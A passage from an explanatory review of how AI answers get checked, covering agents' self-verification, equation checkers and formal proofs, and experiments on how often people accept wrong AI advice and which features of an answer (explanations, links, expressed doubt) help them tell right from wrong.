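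P(right | passed) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

= 0.3193 × 0.9025 / (0.3193 × 0.9025 + 0.6807 × 0.3857) ≈ 0.52

Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 are right and 68 are wrong. The check passes 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones. (The reported 51.52% is slightly lower because it averages the ten agents' separate results.) If 80% of first solutions were right, 90% of the solutions the same check passed would be right, but only about 61% of its alarms would be, because there would be fewer errors to find. The 92.65% accuracy of its alarms therefore also depends on how often the agents' first solutions were wrong.

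The four strongest agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected 49% to 58% of their wrong solutions. The six weaker ones detected 63% to 72%. This fits the earlier finding that strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But the strong agents fixed 68% to 76% of the errors they detected, compared with 24% to 55% for the others.

Average accuracy rose from 31.93% for the first solutions to 57.34% at the end, a much larger gain than reasoning models get from reflection in mathematics. Errors detected and repaired in the first round account for roughly 18 of the 25 points. The rest probably came from later rounds, which the researchers didn't classify. An agent that misses a mistake in its first check may still find it later, so the 51.52% doesn't measure how reliable its finished work is.

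Luo and colleagues describe a successful check by an agent that wrote a script to wait for a database to start. The script had to extract the database's name from its address. Before finishing, the agent tested an address that also contained a port number, and the database program reported that no database called "db:5432" existed. The script had mistaken the server and port for the name. If the agent had tested only an address without a port, the script might have passed. The computer applied its rules exactly, but the model had to come up with the test that would expose the error. A model that overlooks port numbers when writing the script may also overlook them when testing it.

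### Learning to check one's own kind of mistake

A common way to improve a weaker model is to train it on a stronger model's complete records. That shows the student how the teacher checks the teacher's solutions, which contain different mistakes from the student's. Luo and colleagues changed who writes the first solution:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
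2. The teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over at that point, with instructions to check the solution, repair any faults and check again.
3. The researchers keep the record only if the final result passes the official tests. They then delete the instructions, since the student won't have them in ordinary use.
4. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's part. The student's own part remains as context, but the training doesn't reward the student for imitating it.

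They compared this method with training on complete teacher records for the same tasks. The table shows accuracy on TerminalBench and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software and differed from the training tasks.

| Student and test | Before training | Complete teacher records | Teacher continues student's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
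| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The new method did better in every comparison and avoided most of the harm that complete records caused on SWE-bench. Another experiment supports the explanation that students benefit from seeing their own mistakes corrected. Qwen3.5-9B reached 33.3% when the teacher checked Qwen3.5-9B's solutions, and 29.2% when the teacher checked its own.

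Better checking and repair account for only part of the gain. On average, the accuracy of first solutions rose by 5.5 points, and the improvement after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. Nobody had trained the students to write better first solutions. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may have influenced the students' earlier decisions.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

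All these agents finish a solution before they test it. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks a model's mathematics while the model is still writing. The program finds completed equations in the text and passes them to computer algebra software, which substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. If the sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model has written after the faulty line. It then adds a remark, worded as if the model had written it, that the line is wrong, and includes the value of each side. The model continues from there, with at most three corrections per question.

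Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and interrupts the model only if the check fails. On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more tokens. Nearly all the improvement came from answers in which the program found a faulty equation. Qwen3-30B gained most on problems that it solved on some attempts but not others. The method adds no knowledge, so it mainly helps models avoid slips on problems they can already solve.

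In Tsui's experiments, the word "Wait" prompted models to correct errors, but the experimenter knew where the errors were and placed it after each one. Here a program adds "Wait" when it detects an error. However, the program doesn't check the model's equations against the problem. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a model that gets ten cents may write 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. The program would accept this equation because the arithmetic is correct, even though the subtraction doesn't answer the question.

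### Rule-based checks and the five conditions

| Condition | Proof checker | Tests that an agent chooses | Equation checks during the working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate that the checker can reject | Yes | Yes | Only in part, since they test a step and not a complete answer |
| Standard is a rule or evidence | Yes | Yes, for whatever the test covers | Yes, for explicit equations |
| Starts when needed | Yes, if every proof has to pass | Nearly always, though the test may be trivial | Yes, for every equation the program can read |
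| Errors differ from generation | Yes for the proof, not necessarily for the statement | Only partly, since the model chooses the test | Yes, but misreadings pass |
| Verdict changes the output | Yes, an invalid proof doesn't count | About half of detected errors get repaired | Yes, the model has to continue from the correction |

A proof checker comes closer to meeting all five conditions than anything else considered so far. But it needs a formal statement, and most questions people ask a language model don't have one. No program can apply fixed rules to decide whether an essay is persuasive or whether a patient should have an operation.

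Even software, which consists of rules, is only partly suited to such checks. A program can easily recognize a crash, but if an online shop lets customers use the same discount code twice, nothing crashes and the code runs as written. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of finding them with language models, but these methods share the problems of learned checkers.

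### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A formal statement can also be wrong. Suppose somebody wants a program to sort a list but requires only that the output be in ascending order, forgetting to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does.

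Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as models make proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right statement and assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but the point holds. They also describe how Claude translated a piece of software into a formal language and found real bugs, which led to 16 sets of corrections. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't settle whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about such methods but says hearing that a system has been "formally verified" doesn't give him much confidence in it, because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

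The risk is greatest when the same model writes both the statement and the proof. If it misinterprets the request, it may formalize the wrong statement and then write a valid proof of it. In a 2025 discussion in the Lean community archive, someone asked Auguste Poiroux, who had worked on an AI-written proof, how his team knew that the Lean statements had the intended meaning. He replied that they had checked the critical ones by hand.

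For Fermat's Last Theorem, that meant reading one line about whole numbers. The reader didn't have to understand any of the 29,511 smaller theorems, because an error in how they were stated could not have changed the meaning of the final line. Few requests to a language model can be reduced to one line that the user can check.

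## How often people accept a model's wrong answers

When no program can check an answer, only the person who asked the question is left to check it. The fifth premise in the argument for a slow check is that users don't do this reliably. The premise is hard to test by observing ordinary use, because people often never find out that an answer was wrong. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they know, or decide, when the model is wrong.

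### Over-trust and its opposite

A user can accept a model's wrong answer, which researchers who study advice call over-reliance, or reject a right one, which they call under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure these mistakes, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. How often people agree with a model is a poor measure of this ability, because someone who accepts everything from a very accurate model will nearly always be right without checking anything.

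*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which users give their own answer before they see the advice. Over-reliance then means giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and the opposite mistake is keeping a wrong answer despite right advice.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants could accept or override advice that was right in 75% of cases, so they could err either by accepting wrong advice or by overriding right advice.

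| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted it | 54.2% | 15.3% | 69.5% |
| Participant overrode it | 20.8% | 9.7% | 30.5% |

These people accepted 61% of the wrong advice and overrode 28% of the right advice, so they didn't simply trust it too much. They made the appropriate choice in 63.9% of cases, and would have reached 75% by accepting everything. As checkers, they had a detection rate of 39% and a false rejection rate of 28%, only a little better than a checker that rejects right and wrong advice equally often. A general warning to trust the advice less might just have made them reject more of it, right and wrong alike.

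### An assistant that was right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 people. They registered their predictions in advance. Participants solved seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, reworded to make them less familiar, and typed in their own answers. The assistant was GPT-4o, in a chat window next to each puzzle, and it worked like this:

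1. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Chance decided which.
2. Either way, it presented the answer confidently with a short explanation.
3. If a participant asked about anything else, it behaved normally.
4. Participants decided for themselves whether to consult it and whether to use its answer.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. The people who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right.

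| | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Its answer followed, when consulted | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Final answer right, whether or not consulted | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People who consulted the assistant therefore caught only one wrong answer in five, though checking one takes a line or two of arithmetic.

The 79.8% includes some participants who would have given the same wrong answer without help, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first. Others had probably thought of the answer already and took the assistant's reply as confirmation. Shaw and Nave didn't ask for a first answer, so we can't separate these people from those who gave up a right answer. The comparison with the group that worked alone avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned. In that comparison,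 wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points.

Right advice raised accuracy from 45.8% to 71.0%, and wrong advice lowered it to 31.5%. Since the assistant was right about half the time, people who had it averaged about 51%, slightly better than those who worked alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that some studies measure only whether people do better with AI than without it, and by that standard this assistant helped. If people's behavior stayed the same, the assistant would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time, since (45.8 − 31.5)/(71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36. An assistant that made mistakes people would not make themselves could do more harm, and would have to be right more often to help.

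Participants with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their accuracy rose by only about five points, so they were more overconfident than those who worked alone. Participants who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants got 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Everyone could consult the assistant, except on one randomly chosen puzzle that served as a baseline. The table shows the share of right answers. Its last two columns cover only people who consulted the assistant at least twice.

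| Condition | Everyone, without the assistant | Frequent users, assistant set to be right | Frequent users, assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every column. Frequent users under time pressure still did much better when the assistant was right than people did working alone without time pressure. When the assistant was wrong, these hurried users solved about one puzzle in eight. They rarely had time to reject its answer and work out the correct one. Across the three experiments, time pressure cut the share of wrong answers that people replaced with the correct one by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%.

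Rewards and feedback together raised the share of wrong answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%, and lowered the share of right answers they overrode from 12.4% to 7.8%. Everyone who was offered the money also received feedback, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. By contrast, when Pradhan and Goley gave language models a checklist, most of the models became more suspicious of good and bad statistics alike.

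People given rewards and feedback still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw. Rewards and feedback also made people more accurate on their own, so wrong advice still lowered their accuracy a lot. Including those who rarely used the assistant, they got 45.5% right when it was set to be wrong and 64.2% right without it, a drop of 19 points. The drop was 12 points for people who had no reward or feedback. The 64.2% comes from one puzzle per person, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback made it smaller.

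### "System 3" and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave explain these results by adding a third system to dual-process theory. System 3 is reasoning that takes place outside the brain, in an AI system. They distinguish two ways of using it. In cognitive offloading, people delegate part of a task and stay in charge of the reasoning, as they do with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

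The experiments measured surrender by the answers people gave. When someone consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer, following it counted as surrender, and overriding it and answering correctly counted as offloading. Across all three experiments, people surrendered in 73.2% of these cases and offloaded in 19.7%. In the other 7.1%, they rejected the assistant's answer but gave a different wrong one.

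This measure doesn't capture how much thinking participants did. Someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the assistant agreed would count as having surrendered. We want to know whether people test the candidate answer the assistant supplies, and the label "System 3" doesn't settle that either.

This setup meets some of the five conditions for slow verification, since users can reject the answer and their verdict decides what gets submitted. But nothing ensures that users check when they need to, and a confident answer may remove the doubt that would have prompted them. The fourth condition was also hard to meet in these puzzles, because the assistant made the mistakes people tend to make. Someone whose first thought is ten cents will feel no conflict when the assistant also gives ten cents.

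Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who enjoyed hard thinking or scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to. The odds of following a wrong answer rather than correctly overriding it were 4.4 times as high for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI. They were 0.46 times as high for each standard deviation of enjoyment of hard thinking, and 0.37 times as high for each standard deviation on the intelligence test. In the time-pressure experiment alone, only trust predicted who followed the assistant. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so their ratings may partly reflect how helpful they thought the assistant had been.

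### When accepting the answer is reasonable

Accepting a model's wrong answers isn't necessarily a failure, because people do well to follow a source that is usually right. Participants didn't know that the researchers had rigged the assistant, and their experience with chatbots may have given them good reason to expect right answers. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Nave said on a conference call that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it" (The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026)).

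The experiments support the objection even for the best checkers, the people with rewards and feedback. They replaced 37.1% of wrong answers with right ones and overrode 7.8% of right answers, which in these puzzles meant getting them wrong. With these correction and corruption rates, the earlier condition c > γ · p/(1 − p) means that checking improves on the assistant's answers only if fewer than about 83% of them are right. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, people who checked at these rates would be right about 89% of the time (0.95 × 0.922 + 0.05 × 0.371), so they would do better to accept every answer.

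People might override the assistant less if they knew it was so accurate, which would reduce the loss. But they seldom know how accurate a model is on the kind of question they are asking. A model can be excellent at arithmetic and poor at film trivia, yet write equally well about both. The objection also applies less to the third experiment than to the first, because participants in the third received feedback after every puzzle and could have noticed that the assistant was often wrong. But with only seven puzzles, they had little time to learn this.

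It can therefore be reasonable for users not to check a model's answers, but that doesn't weaken the fifth premise, which is about whether they do check. If anything, it gives developers more reason to build a check into the system, since users who are right to trust a model on average will also accept its occasional wrong answers.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who doubts an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention so that their AI assistant, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost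 always be wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the assistant declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The assistant had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the assistant and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added a payment rule for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The researchers announced this rule once in the third experiment and repeated it with every question in the fourth. In the fifth, they also displayed the assistant's answer automatically, so participants could not avoid seeing it.

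| | Declined, no assistant | Declined, with assistant | Right, no assistant | Right, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third experiment, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth experiment, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth experiment, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth experiment, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth experiment, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

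Averaged over the three experiments, people playing for no money got 27.5% of the questions right without the assistant and 9.2% with it. Wrong advice must have led people to give up right answers that they knew or would have guessed, because only replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would not have lowered the share of right answers.

The confidence ratings suggest that most participants believed the assistant's answers, and didn't just write them down because nothing was at stake. In the third experiment, participants with no money at stake and no assistant rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right. Those with no money at stake who had an assistant rated their confidence at 75.9 but got only 10% right.

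Money changed people's behavior slightly. In the fourth experiment, it reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the assistant from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six on average, and it made them somewhat more willing to decline. Marcoccia and her co-authors had predicted that the assistant would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments. Money raised the accuracy of people with the assistant in all three, but raised the accuracy of people without the assistant only in the third experiment.

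Over-trust cost these participants money. In the fifth experiment, people with both the assistant and money at stake got 14% of questions right, declined 7% and got 79% wrong, which works out to an average loss of 6.5 cents per question. People without the assistant lost less than one cent per question, and declining every question would have cost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the advice was nearly always wrong. Participants didn't know that the questions were chosen to defeat the assistant, and delegating can be sensible in general but still fail on six unusual questions. The design does isolate the effect of wrong advice from the benefits of right advice.

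The study doesn't measure the net effect of using AI, so the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% doesn't show what happens to people who use chatbots. If an assistant is usually right, fewer people saying "I don't know" would mostly be an improvement. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest of the six questions, about a character's car, but often answered the others correctly. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

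### Doctors and everyday users

Puzzles and film trivia matter little to the people answering them. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that his study was "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. Professionals know more about their subject and have more reason to be careful, so they might be better checkers.

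Medical trials give only partial support to this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added serious mistakes. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had access to the model, so the trial does not show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice.

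*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support helped them greatly, but incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without any.

Experience partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from an actual AI, and no chatbot explained them, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to apparent machine advice rather than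 to a language model.

Physicians can also benefit too little from a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases with their usual resources, and half also had a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A study that measured only over-trust would have missed this loss. But the scores don't show whether the physicians rejected good suggestions or never got them, since the model's answers may have depended on how the physicians phrased their questions. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* notes that this trial left open whether physicians would change their initial decisions after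 getting AI advice.

There is less evidence about ordinary users. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews a study in which people researched consumer products with either a language model or a conventional search engine. Language model users tended to accept the first answer they got, even on difficult tasks where the model's accuracy was low. In another study, people with access to AI checked facts less when they answered medical questions, and did worse. However, the review finds that average accuracy in controlled experiments is about the same with language models as with web search. The mistakes people accept from a model may replace others they would have accepted from the web.

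*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks at students' mathematics work outside the laboratory and interprets a decline in what they retained as cognitive surrender on a large scale. A student who copies a right answer learns less but hasn't accepted an error, so the decline doesn't show how often people miss a model's mistakes. Learning less could still lead people to miss more mistakes in the long run, because they can't check an answer with a method they never learned.

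*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. They therefore seem less likely to check a diagnosis or a legal argument than a sum, which they could check with a calculator.

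## What makes people trust a fluent answer too much or too little

Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong answers they consulted, and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants almost stopped saying "I don't know". Neither result shows which features of an answer made people accept it. Other researchers have varied features such as an answer's length, explanation or links.

A useful feature helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, which we can measure as

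gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

J, the detection rate minus the false rejection rate, equals the share of correct answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. A feature that raises both shares equally makes people more trusting but no better at checking.

### Text that is easy to read

In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colors that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the hard-to-read ones. The colors had nothing to do with whether the statements were true, so people apparently took ease of reading as a sign of truth.

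Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*. They argue that the user's System 1 accepts a fluent answer before System 2 can question it. They also describe "false confirmation", in which a user's hunch and the model's answer are both wrong but agree, so each seems to support the other. They report no experiment of their own.

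Even if easy reading encourages trust, making text harder to read doesn't seem to make people reason better. Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that students did better on Frederick's three-item test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle, when it was printed in a hard-to-read font. But in 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the share of right answers. The difficult fonts slowed people down slightly, with little sign that they reasoned more carefully. A delay doesn't give readers a rule or any evidence for checking the answer.

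Since nearly all of a language model's answers read well, ease of reading may make people trust the right and wrong ones alike.

### Longer answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's reliability from its text. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities that users don't normally see.

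The models' own confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. For people who rated their confidence after reading the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence scores therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations didn't convey most of it to readers.

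A second measure was calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy. The researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Suppose people give half the answers 90% confidence and the other half 60%, but only 60% and 50% of them are right. The error is then 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10, or 20 percentage points. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were overconfident in the answers.

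In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the first measure with long explanations and 57% with none. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are old models, but this is a mistake readers make, and they could make it with newer models too.

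### Explanations and reasoning traces

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from the effect of links to sources. Their 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants could open Theta's links but were told not to search the web.

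| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first two gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

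Without links, an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right answers. At these rates, it would improve people's average accuracy as long as Theta was right more than about 29% of the time. But the explanation also made people less curious. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% when Theta was right, and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

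People can also trust an answer too little when it comes without an explanation or links. Participants rejected a third of the correct answers presented this way, and 28 wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation.

A reasoning trace shows more of the working, so it might give readers more to check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this by giving high-school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that they mostly couldn't solve. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

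| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their figures support when they conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments really help. The trace left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and produced as large a gap as the two-sided arguments did. Each percentage is also based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, including the fall from 54.2% to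 46.9% with two-sided arguments.

The participants' ratings give a better reason for concern. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Palod and colleagues suggest that when people find a trace easy to follow, they assume its answer must be right. The ratings can't prove this, because confusing traces may be more common when the answer is wrong.

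Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then its explanation. Their accuracy improved after they saw the answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, when accuracy did not improve further.

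None of these experiments tested a label such as "verified". Readers might accept such a label even more readily than an explanation, even when the check behind it is weak, because it gives them nothing to examine.

### Links and visible contradictions

Links were the only feature in Kim and colleagues' main comparison that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of links from language models. Invented or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look more credible.

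Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one for every answer that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time and accepted Theta's answer the other 63%. Those who had links but didn't open them were right 24% of the time. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

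Adding an explanation to the links raised people's acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7 points. At these rates, people do better with both if the model is right more than about 57% of the time, because the added acceptance of right answers then outweighs the added acceptance of wrong ones. If the model is right less often than that, they do better with links alone.

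An explanation can also contradict the answer it is meant to support. Theta's answer to one question was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted them, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so other features of those questions could explain part of the difference.

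In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each looked for a factual or logical error in one explanation of a moral judgment. They reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing premise. They also reported one in 16% of the sound explanations. Those who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read a sound explanation. Missing premises were the most common flaw in a set of explanations that six models had written without planted errors.

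### Expressed doubt

Models could also flag uncertain answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of them. For some, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". Everyone could search the web.

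| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expressed doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |

The improvement is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrase gave no information about whether an answer was right. The phrase seems to have helped by prompting people to look for evidence. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

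Impersonal doubt also lowered acceptance of right answers from about 95% to 83% within the group that saw it, and first-person doubt lowered it from about 93% to 89%. People rated their willingness to use a system that expressed first-person doubt at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the system that never expressed doubt. These participants still did worse on questions the system got wrong than people with no AI system, who answered 65% of those questions correctly.

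Steyvers and colleagues tried matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence. They had models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and showed them to people regardless of how confident the model was. When they then kept only the cases in which the wording fit the model's confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

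However, their final answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because the participants knew too little about the subjects to find better ones. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. In the earlier formula, matched wording raised the detection rate d but not the repair rate r. Doubt probably improved answers in the medical study because its participants could search for the right ones.

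The exact phrase that introduces an answer also affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 68% with "I would answer it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If a model used the last phrase for answers that were right 60% of the time, people would disregard most of the right ones.

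Confident wording may discourage scrutiny. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people reported errors in 41% of explanations with words such as "definitely", 47% of those with neutral wording and 50% of those with hedged wording. Their agreement with the verdict hardly changed. These averages appear to include sound explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, but the effect was strongest for explanations with missing premises.

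In its design guidance, Microsoft includes doubt expressed in the first person among its examples, and warns that measures against over-trust can backfire and need testing with real users.

### When a check is worth the effort

Many of these results make sense if people check when they expect it to be worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe three things a person can do with an AI system's suggestion: accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. People weigh the effort of each against what they expect to gain. We can write the case for checking with the rates used earlier. A check is worthwhile if

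V · [(1 − p)dr − pfh] > C

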